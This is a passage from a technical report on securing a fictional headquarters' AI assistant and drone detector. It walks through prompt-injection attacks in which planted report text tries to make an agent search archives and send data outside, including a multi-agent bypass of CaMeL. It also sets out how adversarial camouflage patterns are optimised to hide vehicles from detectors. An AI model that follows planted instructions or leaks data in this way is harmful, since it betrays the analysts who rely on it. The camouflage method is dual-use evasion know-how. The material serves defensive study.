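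This works for a summary that goes straight to an analyst. It fails when the next step depends on what the document says, because the privileged model can't choose a step based on text it can't see. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model pass back only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false values, and choices from a fixed list, none of which can express a command.

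At Alder, the quarantined model could report the bridge as intact, damaged, destroyed or unknown, and give the number of vehicles nearby. If the answer is "destroyed", the privileged model can search for another crossing. The report has no field that could hold a planted order to search for something else. The software should also limit how many values it accepts, because a long list of numbers could spell out a sentence.

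Jacob and colleagues built agents of this kind for shopping, scheduling meetings and fixing software. In all three, the success rate of planted instructions fell to zero, which is expected as long as the software enforces the restricted data types. But someone has to design the fields in advance, and a report that matters because of an unexpected detail won't fit them.

### One request through CaMeL

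CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the two-model pattern with labels on data and rules about how that data may be used. The privileged model writes a short program, and separate software, the interpreter, runs it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, each rule is a function that takes the requested action, its inputs and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

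Suppose an analyst asks Alder's assistant to summarise the latest report on the bridge and send the summary to the engineer officer named in it. An opponent wrote the report and planted an instruction in it to search the archive for air-defence positions and send them to an outside address.

1. **Plan.** The privileged model sees only the request and the tool descriptions. It writes four steps: fetch the report, have it summarised, have the officer's address extracted, and send the summary to that address.
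2. **Fetch.** The interpreter fetches the report and labels it as coming from an untrusted public source. The privileged model doesn't see it.
3. **Read.** The quarantined model summarises the report and extracts the address. It may obey the planted instruction, but it has no search tool. At worst, it returns a false summary and the opponent's address.
4. **Label.** The interpreter stores both answers. They came from an untrusted report, so both keep its label.
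5. **Check.** The program now tries to send the message. Alder's rule accepts only addresses from the analyst's request or the headquarters directory. This address came from the report, so the interpreter denies the action.

The order to search the archive fails at step 3, because the program has no such search and nothing in the report can add one. The attempt to redirect the summary fails at step 5. The rule would also block an address in a genuine report, so the analyst would have to look up the officer.

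Designers have to write each rule for its task. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an email example with a different rule, where the subject and body must be trusted but the recipient's address may come from untrusted text. That is reasonable for sending a fixed message to someone who has asked for it. Alder's summaries always derive from outside reports, so its rule has to control who receives them.

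If the analyst had named the officer in the request, the message would have gone to the right person, but it might still have said that a destroyed bridge was intact.

### How well CaMeL works and what it costs

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the success rate of ready-made attacks from 33.3% to 1.7%. It also reduced the share of user tasks the agent finished, from 44.5% to 37.1% under attack and from 61.9% to 57.7% without an attack. The attacks that still succeeded may have corrupted the content of a planned action, but He and colleagues don't break them down.

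*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that an attack can succeed when agents work together. In the demonstration, one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL, without additional rules on data. The coordinating agent received a summary that contained a planted instruction and pasted it into its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the applicants' details to the correct person and then to the attacker.

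Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that protecting each agent separately can't guarantee the safety of a system with two or more agents if any tool returns untrusted data. Their version, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model can't access the data.

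Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each of five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%, though the researchers caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still defeat GPT-5.5. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection against new actions doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is, although it does require a correct interpreter and honest tool descriptions.

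On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of tasks finished by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by about 0.9 for the strongest two. One reason for the drop is that the privileged model must write a program to handle data it has never seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to make the agents useful at all.

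CaMeL's plans can also contain branches. If a plan alerts the engineers when a report describes the bridge as damaged, an opponent can trigger the alert by writing that the bridge is damaged. The designers have permitted the alert, but the opponent can choose when it happens.

Other work aims to make the system easier to verify. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on a plan before it runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes changes for use in companies, including a stricter programming language that would let software trace the flow of data in advance. It also explains that an ordinary sandbox is not enough, because a planted instruction can still send secrets in a plausible message if the sandbox permits email. Neither these proposals nor the benchmark measurements above show how CaMeL would cope with a headquarters' daily work.

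### False content that gives no orders

An opponent who can't command the assistant can still lie to it. A false report that a brigade has left the border may contain no instructions, and an assistant that summarises it faithfully passes on the lie. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading content from the attacks they try to stop. This omission is serious for Alder because the worst outcome in its threat table is a false report that starts an operation against another state.

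Provenance, the record of where information came from, helps analysts judge it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend that agents show where the key parts of a response originated. At Alder, the software should attach this record rather than the model, since a model that has read planted text could invent a citation. CaMeL's labels already carry much of the necessary information. However, provenance only establishes the route a report took, so a false report sent from a stolen partner account will still appear to come from a trusted source.

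Corroboration makes the opponent falsify more than one source. In Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, for example, the quarantined model scores each customer review separately from 0 to 10, and the software takes the median, or middle score. If Alder takes the median of nine estimates of how many tanks are near the bridge, an opponent who plants four false high estimates can raise it only as far as the highest honest one, but an opponent who plants five can set it freely.

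Reading each report separately also prevents a planted instruction in one from changing how the model reads the others. But an attacker can set up five websites cheaply, and all nine reports may repeat one original claim. The software should therefore group reports by origin before counting them. A claim that could start an operation should also need support from a different kind of source, such as Alder's own drone.

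Human approval is the usual last resort and can catch a lie that no label reveals, but its weakness is the reviewer's workload. Suppose the assistant makes 300 approval requests a day and an officer spends one minute on each, which takes five hours. If one request in 3,000 is hostile, the officer sees one every ten days. During an offensive, the number of requests might triple, leaving only 20 seconds for each in the same five hours. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Meta warns that users may confirm warnings blindly, but neither measures how often this happens.

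Alder should therefore ask for approval rarely and show the officer the exact message, its recipient and its sources instead of the assistant's explanation. For high-stakes actions, the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend requiring both a person's approval and agreement among several agents. The same planted text may manipulate all agents built on the same model, so Alder shouldn't count their agreement as independent evidence. Testers can slip known bad requests into the queue and measure how many the officers catch when requests arrive at peacetime and wartime rates.

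### A design for Alder's assistant

Alder holds information at several classification levels. The classic rule for such systems is "no read up, no write down", which means that nobody reads above their clearance and no secret flows to a lower level. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents. The rule protects secrecy, but it allows a public web page to move up into a secret system, which is how planted text arrives. Each item therefore needs one label for how secret it is and another for how far Alder trusts its source.

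This design splits the assistant into several programs. A collector on an unclassified network fetches web pages and has no access to the archive. A one-way link carries the pages up to the secret network. There, a quarantined model reads each document separately, fills in a form with fixed choices and stores its free-text summary where the planner, a privileged model, can't see it. The planner sees the analyst's request and the completed forms. It writes a program, and a CaMeL-style interpreter checks every action the program takes. If Alder later adds more agents, they should use the two channels of multi-CaMeL.

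| Movement of information | Main danger | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Web page or partner report into the archive | Planted instructions or lies | One-way transfer; the "untrusted" label stays |
| Archive file to an analyst | The analyst lacks clearance | Check the analyst's permissions on every search |
| Summary to someone inside the headquarters | The summary contains secrets from its sources | Give it the highest classification of any source; send it only to people cleared for that level |
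| Summary to a partner or a lower level | A leak | A release officer approves the exact text; separate software sends it |
| Text into long-term memory | A planted instruction returns later | Store only what an analyst typed, and delete it after a set time |

The assistant can no longer send anything outside the headquarters, and only the release officer can move information to a lower classification level. This will slow cooperation with partners. If the assistant reads one secret file and nine public pages, its summary counts as secret even if it uses only the public pages, so release requests could multiply quickly. Alder could reduce them by letting analysts limit a task, before it starts, to sources that the partner may see.

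Open-ended research will suffer most. An analyst can't tell this assistant to follow whatever leads it finds, because a lead in free text never reaches the planner. Instead, the analyst has to read the summary and make a new request. That takes longer, but it puts a person between an untrusted report and each new search. Alder should still choose a model that resists planted text well, because a quarantined model that obeys such text can write a false summary.

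Fokou also describes a useful test of the controls, in which testers assume that the attacker has already taken over the model and send harmful actions directly to the software that must stop them. His system blocked 98.9% of 280 such attacks in its normal setting and all of them in its strictest, although these are one researcher's tests of his own software. Alder's testers should do the same with the interpreter, and treat any route that sends an archive file outside as a fault to fix before fielding. They should separately plant false reports and count how many change the conclusion a commander receives.

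## How patterns and objects make a vision model miss a target

To defeat the detector on Alder's reconnaissance drone, an opponent has to change what the camera records by altering a vehicle or the ground around it.

### From pixels to boxes

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked YOLOv2, a detector that processes an image in a single pass. YOLOv2 reduces the image to a grid with 1/32 of the original resolution, so a picture of 640 × 640 pixels becomes 20 × 20 cells. It predicts five boxes for each cell, or 2,000 in total. Every box has a position, a size, an objectness score (the estimated probability that it contains any object) and a score for each object class. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold and, where several overlap, keeps the one with the highest score.

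Suppose the best box around a truck has an objectness of 0.9 and a "truck" score of 0.8, and the software multiplies the two and applies a threshold of 0.4. The result is 0.72, so the detector reports a truck. To hide the truck, an opponent can lower the objectness to 0.3, which cuts the result to 0.24. To disguise it, they can keep the objectness the same and shift the class scores, so that "truck" falls to 0.1 and "bus" rises to 0.8. To create a false target, they have to raise the objectness of a box on empty ground.

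Hiding the truck is harder than the example suggests, because the attacker has to push every box on it below the threshold. If only the best box fails, the detector reports the second-best. A pattern meant to hide a target can also disguise it by accident. One of the patterns that Thys and colleagues trained to hide people came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector's "teddy bear" score exceeded its "person" score.

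### Camouflage for people and camouflage for models

A camouflage net hides an object's colours and outline from anyone who looks. But nets are impractical for large objects such as aircraft, which may keep a recognisable outline even under a net, according to *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), a Dutch study with a co-author from the defence ministry. An adversarial pattern that covers only a small part of the aircraft can hide all of it from a vision model.

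Ordinary camouflage affects models too. For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), researchers collected 303 photographs of military vehicles under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage. The main difficulty is telling similar vehicles apart, because the camouflage hides the details that distinguish them. An opponent who only wants a tank to pass for a less important vehicle may therefore not need an optimised pattern.

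Decoys create false targets, and often have to both trigger a model's detection and convince the person who checks it. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reports that Gen. David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 is no longer enough and that decoys need to imitate an aircraft's signature and daily activity.

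### How an attacker calculates a pattern

With white-box access, or with a copy of the model, the attacker can start from random pixels and improve them step by step. In each round, software pastes the pattern onto the vehicles in a batch of photographs, runs the detector and works out which change to each pixel would lower the score. The detector's own weights stay fixed. The goal is:

- minimise over P: [average over x and t of S(x, P, t)] + α·N(P) + β·V(P)

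P is the pattern, x is a photograph and t is a random set of viewing conditions, such as angle, apparent size and brightness. S is the highest objectness score in the resulting picture. N and V are penalties, and α and β are their weights.

Averaging over many conditions is called expectation over transformation. Suppose pattern A lowers the score to 0.05 from directly overhead but leaves it at 0.85 from the side, while pattern B gives 0.30 from both. If the two views are equally likely, A averages 0.45 and B averages 0.30, so the procedure selects B, even though A works better from directly overhead. The choice of conditions also affects the pattern's design. Adhikari and colleagues rotated their patterns through a full circle, because aircraft seen from above can point in any direction, and most of the resulting designs were circular.

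N, the non-printability score, measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. If the pattern calls for a red of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and the nearest ink gives (0.8, 0.2, 0.1), the pixel adds about 0.14 to the penalty. Without this term, the attacker could produce a pattern that depends on colours only a screen can show. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) bases the printability limit on measured ink colours.

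V is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it favours smooth areas of colour. Smooth areas are useful because fine detail is lost at a distance. If a camera records 10 cm of ground per pixel and the attacker prints a pattern 200 pixels wide on a sheet 1.2 m across, the sheet is only 12 camera pixels wide in the image. Each camera pixel then blends about 17 columns of the pattern, so alternating black and white columns would reach the detector as plain grey.

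A pattern can satisfy all three terms and still fail outdoors, because the average covers only the conditions that the attacker included. Sunlight, glare, folds in the material and the camera's colour processing may not be among them. Thys and colleagues always placed their pattern at the centre of a person during training, and the detector usually found the person when the pattern was off-centre.

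Some of the most dramatic results came from altering digital images rather than physical objects. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, cites a patch that cut a YOLO detector's mean average precision from 65.7% to 0.02%. This measure combines precision and recall across all thresholds, averaged over the object classes. Adhikari and colleagues explain that the patch was a fixed block of pixels in the corner of the digital image, with values that could lie outside the range a real image allows.

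### Results on a screen

Thys and colleagues pasted their patterns onto people in a standard set of pedestrian photographs. They counted whatever YOLOv2 detected in the unaltered photographs as correct, so its recall started at 100% by definition. A patch of random noise lowered recall to 87%. The most effective patch, optimised to reduce objectness (the model's score for whether a region contains any object), lowered recall to 26%. A patch optimised to reduce only the "person" score lowered it to 78%.

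The noise patch is an important control because anything that covers part of a person makes the person harder to detect. Adhikari and colleagues used the same control when they pasted patches onto aircraft in 850 overhead images. The large patch was a fifth of the width and height of the box around the aircraft, and the small one was a tenth.

| Patch | Average precision with random noise | Average precision with the optimised pattern |
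|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch reduced detection the most, but about half of its effect came from covering the aircraft. The small patch covered 1% of the box, and nearly all of its effect came from the pattern. A less colourful version of the small patch was much weaker, and two smaller patches were no better than one. Adhikari and colleagues never printed a patch, though they expected a similar effect in real life.

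A camera viewing a vehicle from the side cannot see a patch on its roof, so other researchers optimise a texture for the whole body. Three well-known methods did this mainly in simulators. CAMOU trained a second network to predict how the detector would score a painted car, because the simulator could not calculate how changes to the paint would affect the score. DTA trained a network to reproduce how light and shadow fall on a new texture, and ACTIVE projected one pattern onto a car from three directions so that it would fit vehicles of different shapes.

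### Printed patterns and model cars

Thys and colleagues also printed a patch about 40 cm square and filmed people holding it. They report that it seemed to work quite well when held in the right position, but they give no success rate.

Researchers often test vehicle textures on scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) uses a simulated car viewed from eight elevations and at every two degrees around it, for a total of 1,440 directions. The researchers then printed the texture for a 1:24 scale model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes camouflage designed with image-editing software. In digital tests, it lowered average precision by at least 47.1% on detectors not used in its design. In the physical test, the researchers projected the camouflage onto model vehicles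 on a white board and photographed them with a phone, and detection confidence clearly fell.

These tests use a real camera, and some use real ink, so they are better evidence than a simulation. They can't replace a test on a full-sized vehicle because they leave out dirt, haze and the movement of a drone.

### Real cars filmed from above

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one of the few such tests in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They printed patterns on coated paper, placed them on or around three cars and filmed the cars from a building, at a height of 40 m above a side street, and from a drone 60 m above a car park. The detector was YOLOv3, which they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. The table gives the average objectness score with the pattern as a share of the score without it, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

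| Car and place | Roof, sun | Roof, shade | Roof, moving | Strips around the car, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, street | 25% | 26% | 34% | 43% |
| White, street | 29% | 20% | 29% | 75% |
| Grey, car park | 51% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| White, car park | 75% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Blue, car park | not tested | 21% | not tested | not tested |

Lowering a car's detection score doesn't always hide the car. If the score starts at 0.9 and the car keeps 75% of it, the result is 0.67, which is still above the threshold of 0.5 that Du and colleagues used elsewhere in the study. If the car keeps only 21%, the score falls to 0.19 and the model misses it. The white car kept far more of its score in the car park than on the street. Distance may be the reason, but the camera and the pattern also differed.

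In digital tests, the strips around the car lowered scores by 81%, compared with 71% for the roof pattern, but outdoors the roof pattern was stronger on both cars. Another overhead study, *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), also reports strong results from patterns placed around the target. This method suits an attacker who doesn't want to cover the vehicle, but Du and colleagues' results show that an attacker who compares designs only digitally can pick the wrong one.

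Du and colleagues report no outdoor test of a printed random pattern for comparison. In the car park, random patterns lowered the detector's scores by 51% on a screen, while the optimised patterns lowered them outdoors by 49% on the grey car and 25% on the white one. Much of the optimised patterns' effect there may therefore have come from simply covering the roof. The street results are more convincing, because random patterns lowered scores by only 29% on a screen and the printed roof patterns lowered them by 66% to 80% outdoors. The conditions also favoured the attacker, who knew everything about the detector and had trained each pattern on pictures of the place where it would be used.

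*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports the same outdoor results, so it isn't a second field test. In its new digital results, an optimised roof pattern lowered the mean average precision of a YOLOv3 detector from 56% to 6%, but a random pattern lowered it to 20%. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns, but for the roof, a random pattern was enough to cause over 70% of it.

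### Newer detectors

Most of these experiments used YOLOv2 or YOLOv3, which are old by 2026 standards. *VFACamou* (2026) compares clothing patterns on eight detectors. In digital tests, its own pattern succeeded in 56% of attempts against YOLOv9, 66% against YOLOv8 and 40% against YOLOv3. AdvYolo, the usual name for the method of Thys and colleagues, succeeded 48% of the time against YOLOv8 but only 0.1% against YOLOv9. A new detector may therefore be almost immune to an old pattern but still vulnerable to a newer one.

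The researchers also printed their textures and filmed people outdoors in different poses and at different distances. They report that the textures still worked on several detectors, including YOLOv8. But they counted each frame separately, and a person or vehicle usually appears in many frames, so the success rate per frame is a poor measure of whether a target stays hidden for a whole pass. If that rate were 56% and the frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden in five frames would be only about 6%. The real chance is probably higher because successive frames look alike.

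*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) is aimed at defence and tests whether patterns transfer between YOLOv9, 10, 11 and 12. The patterns are made of simple cells in a restricted set of colours, which makes them closer to existing military camouflage. Against vision-language models, an opponent can also use signs like those that misled GPT-4o.

### Infrared and radar

A thermal camera records heat radiation, so paint matters only if it changes how the surface radiates. The radiation depends on the surface's temperature T and on its emissivity ε, the share of the maximum possible radiation that it gives off. An opaque surface also reflects radiation from its surroundings, which have a temperature Tₛ. The total is roughly proportional to:

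- ε·T⁴ + (1 − ε)·Tₛ⁴

A truck's engine cover at 47 °C (320 K), in surroundings at 17 °C (290 K), looks to a thermal camera like a perfect radiator at about 44 °C if its emissivity is 0.9. If its emissivity is 0.5, it looks like one at about 33 °C, although the metal is just as hot.

Attackers can create a thermal pattern by changing a surface's temperature or emissivity. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reviews early attacks that used light bulbs or heating films, which need a power supply and careful control. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes passive methods, including clothing with patches of insulation and boards made of materials with different emissivities. Many of these attacks target person detectors, so they don't show how well the same materials would work on a truck with a hot engine.

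A fixed thermal pattern also loses its sharp edges and drifts as conditions change. *AdvDyn* (2026) addresses this with a patch of 24 small panels whose emissivity can be switched electrically, so the attacker can change the pattern to suit the scene. The researchers built the panels, but such a device is more expensive and more fragile than paint.

Radar measures reflected radio waves, so a visible pattern does not affect it unless the pattern's coating also absorbs or scatters those waves. To hide a truck from radar or make a false truck appear, an opponent needs radar-absorbing materials or metal reflectors.

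### What armies have tried

Tyres began to appear on the wings of Russian bombers in about August 2023. The War Zone suggested that they were meant to confuse missiles that compare a camera image with stored pictures of a target. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings. Moore was giving an example of how models fail, and cited no test results or missile that had missed its target, but The War Zone took the remark as confirmation of its theory.

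The same report shows outlines of Tu-95 bombers painted on the tarmac at Engels air base and mentions a painted submarine with a fake sail at a naval base. The War Zone infers that these were meant to attract missiles, but doesn't report that any missile hit one instead of a real target.

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began sharing pictures of trucks with black-and-white stripes and said the paint would confuse AI-enabled drones, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identified two patterns from social media images, one with stripes and one with leaf-like swirls.

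Nothing published shows that anyone optimised these patterns against a detector. They may work only because they are unfamiliar. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint makes a truck look less like the images used to train a classifier. He expected any one design to work only briefly, because the drone's owner could retrain the classifier. The trucks' owner could then repaint. The effect of random patterns in the laboratory makes his explanation plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real truck.

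Ukrainian officers dispute that the paint works. Maj. Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, said on 3 June that his forces would hit the trucks however Russia painted them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. He has an obvious interest in saying so. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL only that both sides keep adapting. None of these reports compares how often drones found striped trucks with how often they found plain ones.

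Such a comparison would also need to separate the stages of an attack. Newdick thinks the paint is meant for the search, when software scans a road for targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that the developers of Russia's Tyuvik drone describe a person choosing the target first. In that case, stripes that confuse a model may only make the truck easier for that person to find.

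In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test of a detector from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that engineers had trained on people walking. Eight US Marines tried to approach it without being detected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a small tree, and the detector missed all eight. The story comes from a DARPA official's recollection, not a published trial, and doesn't involve optimised patterns. It shows that people can defeat a detector without any computation by behaving in ways that its training data didn't include.

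### What limits the attacker

An opponent who doesn't know which detector the drone carries has to hope that a pattern trained on one detector will also fool another. The evidence on this is mixed. Thys and colleagues' patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different structure. Adhikari and colleagues cite later research in which patterns trained on YOLO did fool Faster R-CNN, and training against several detectors at once helped further. This limit matters less at Alder because the opponent may have captured a drone and its detector.

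The changing range is harder to overcome. A truck appears about ten times as wide from 200 m as from 2 km, so the pattern has to work both as a few blurred pixels and as a detailed surface. Alder's threat table counts missed passes, a stricter test than lowering the average score, especially if one detection during a pass is enough to alert someone.

Hiding a target is harder still when a detector uses several sensors, because one treatment has to work in visible light, infrared and perhaps radar. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) notes that the effect of the truck paint depends partly on how drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras and on whether the paint also reduces heat. Detectors that combine sensors are still vulnerable, though. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack on detectors that use visible and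 infrared images together.

Weather affects the detector as well as the pattern. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, simulated weather alone lowered the detector's mean average precision from 56% to 34%. They conclude, as Du and colleagues had, that training a pattern on simulated weather doesn't help. This holds for the average fall in objectness, but the patterns trained with weather did slightly better on mean average precision in all six comparisons. Neither study tested printed patterns in rain or snow, or on a vehicle covered in mud.

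The last limit is that a pattern meant to fool a model can make the target easier for people to see. Newdick points out that striped trucks are much more conspicuous than plain ones, and that a drone could be trained to detect the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, tried to avoid this by limiting how noticeable a patch's colours are. The weak result of Adhikari and colleagues' less colourful patch suggests that muting the colours can make a patch much less effective. An opponent therefore has to judge whether a model or a person is more likely to look at the target first.

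## Keeping a vision-guided system reliable against camouflage

An opponent who captures one of Alder's drones can use its detector to design camouflage patterns, so the drone's designers should expect some patterns to work. They can make the detector harder to fool, check its findings against other frames, sensors and models, and limit what the drone does based on a single detection.

### Training on attacked images

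In adversarial training, engineers attack the pictures that the detector learns from. The goal is:

- minimise over θ: average over x of [max over δ of L(θ, x + δ)]

Here θ is the detector's weights, x is a training picture, δ is an alteration within set limits and L is the detector's error. The inner maximum finds the most harmful alteration, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error it causes. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, approximate this in four steps:

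1. Choose about half of the labelled objects and mark out a square at a random place on each. If the place were fixed, the detector could use the square to locate the object.
2. Divide each square into 64 smaller ones and keep the 32 where changes would affect the error most.
3. Alter those pixels strongly, and every pixel in the picture very slightly, in the direction that increases the error.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error, then repeat.

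Li and colleagues tested the method on Faster R-CNN, using attacks designed against each defence. The table gives average precision for detecting people. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover a person's clothes, tested here on computer-rendered figures.

| Defence | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, patch | Rendered people, no attack | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
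| SAC, which removes suspected patches | 96.2% | 57.1% | 85.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi, which also removes them | 92.3% | 64.4% | 88.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Training on slight changes only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT lowered the score on ordinary photographs by less than one point. Its slight changes to the whole picture were essential, because training on patches alone scored 35.4% against the patch attack, no better than no defence. The benefit also depends on the detector. With DN-DETR, which has a different structure, PBCAT reached only 16.8% against AdvTexture.

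The evidence from real clothing is more limited. Li and colleagues tested PBCAT on four videos from the AdvTexture and AdvCaT teams, and it detected the wearers in most frames, but those teams had not designed the clothes to defeat PBCAT.

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) filmed two people wearing printed adversarial clothes as they turned in front of a camera. The detector trained on slightly altered images missed the wearer in 5% of frames when the clothes were designed against an undefended detector, but in 77% when they were designed against the trained one. The study tested nine defences, but not PBCAT.

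The trained detector also did worse as the wearer moved away, probably because it is weaker on small objects. This is a concern for Alder, whose drone looks for trucks that may be only a few dozen pixels long.

### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a given picture. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents one based on masking. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides, making 120 masked pictures in all.

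If the picture contains one patch, some lines don't cross it, so some masked pictures contain no part of it and the attacker can't influence what the detector finds in them. If one of those pictures still shows enough of the truck for the detector to recognise it, the patch can't hide the truck, however the attacker designs it.

The software then must merge duplicate boxes, and an attacker might try to make a false box replace the good one. ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked picture only if a box from the full picture covers more than 60% of it. If the good box lies inside the truck and covers half of it, any replacement must cover more than 30% of the truck, so the software still reports part of the truck.

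To certify an object in a test picture, the software checks every position the patch could take. Xiang and colleagues did this for a patch covering 1% of the picture, with a detector set to find 80% of objects when there was no attack. They certified 58.9% of objects when the patch was far from the object, 46.7% when it was close, and 18.0% when it could be on the object itself. Average precision without an attack fell from 94.3% to 92.9%.

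The guarantee covers only one patch of limited size, and it ensures only that a correctly labelled box overlaps some part of the object. It doesn't rule out false targets. It also can't cover a pattern painted over a whole vehicle, because any mask that removes the pattern also removes the vehicle.

Patch size is also a problem for the drone, because a patch covering 1% of a 640 × 640 pixel picture is 64 pixels square, large enough to cover a distant truck completely. Certification needs a labelled picture, so the drone can't check in flight whether the guarantee covers the truck below.

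ObjectSeeker also requires a lot of computation. It needs 121 detector runs per picture, and Xiang and colleagues reached 25 pictures a second only with eight graphics processors and further optimisation. Covering two patches with the same lines would take more than 7,000 combinations of masks.

Another type of certified defence guarantees a warning instead of a correct answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to pictures that the model misclassifies even without an attack. Such a defence could suit Alder's image classifier, because an analyst can check doubtful pictures. But DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence for detectors, gave false alerts on 1.4% to 5.2% of unattacked pictures in Xiang and colleagues' tests. At 30 frames a second, even the lower rate means a false alert about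 every 2.4 seconds.

### Removing suspicious regions

Many defences that come without a proof of robustness look for a region that resembles an adversarial patch, erase it and run the detector on the rest of the picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, most of this kind, on 94,000 attacked pictures. Without a defence, the average precision for detecting people was 30.7%. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76%, though PAD took around 30 seconds per picture.

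These defences did better than the certified ones against known attacks. In one test with a single patch, NutNet reached 87% and ObjectSeeker 69%, compared with 32% for the undefended detector. But the patches in these tests were not designed to get past the defences. When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, many of the defences lost much of their effect. PAD held up relatively well, partly because its complexity makes it hard to calculate how to change a patch to get past it, though a patient attacker might still find a way by trial and error.

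Patterned clothes defeated this approach more completely. In Zhang and colleagues' filmed test, the detector missed the wearer in 96% of frames without a defence, and adding NAPGuard or SAC made no difference. Both defences look for a limited region that stands out, which may be why they miss a pattern covering most of the body.

Erasing suspicious regions can also hide harmless objects. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them. In Zhang and colleagues' digital tests, SAC lowered average precision from 88.5% to 48.5% on people wearing a random pattern not designed to deceive anything. A similar filter on Alder's drone might erase a truck under an ordinary camouflage net. The drone should therefore mark a suspicious region and send the picture back unaltered.

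### Several frames

Suppose the drone's detector finds an untreated truck in 90% of frames and a camouflaged one in 30%. To limit false alarms, Alder reports a truck only after three detections in five frames. If the frames are independent, adding the chances of exactly three, four and five detections gives:

- untreated: 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 ≈ 0.99
- camouflaged: 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002 ≈ 0.16

The rule makes a good detector more reliable and a poor one worse. It also reduces false alarms, because an error that occurs in 5% of frames would satisfy the rule only about 0.1% of the time.

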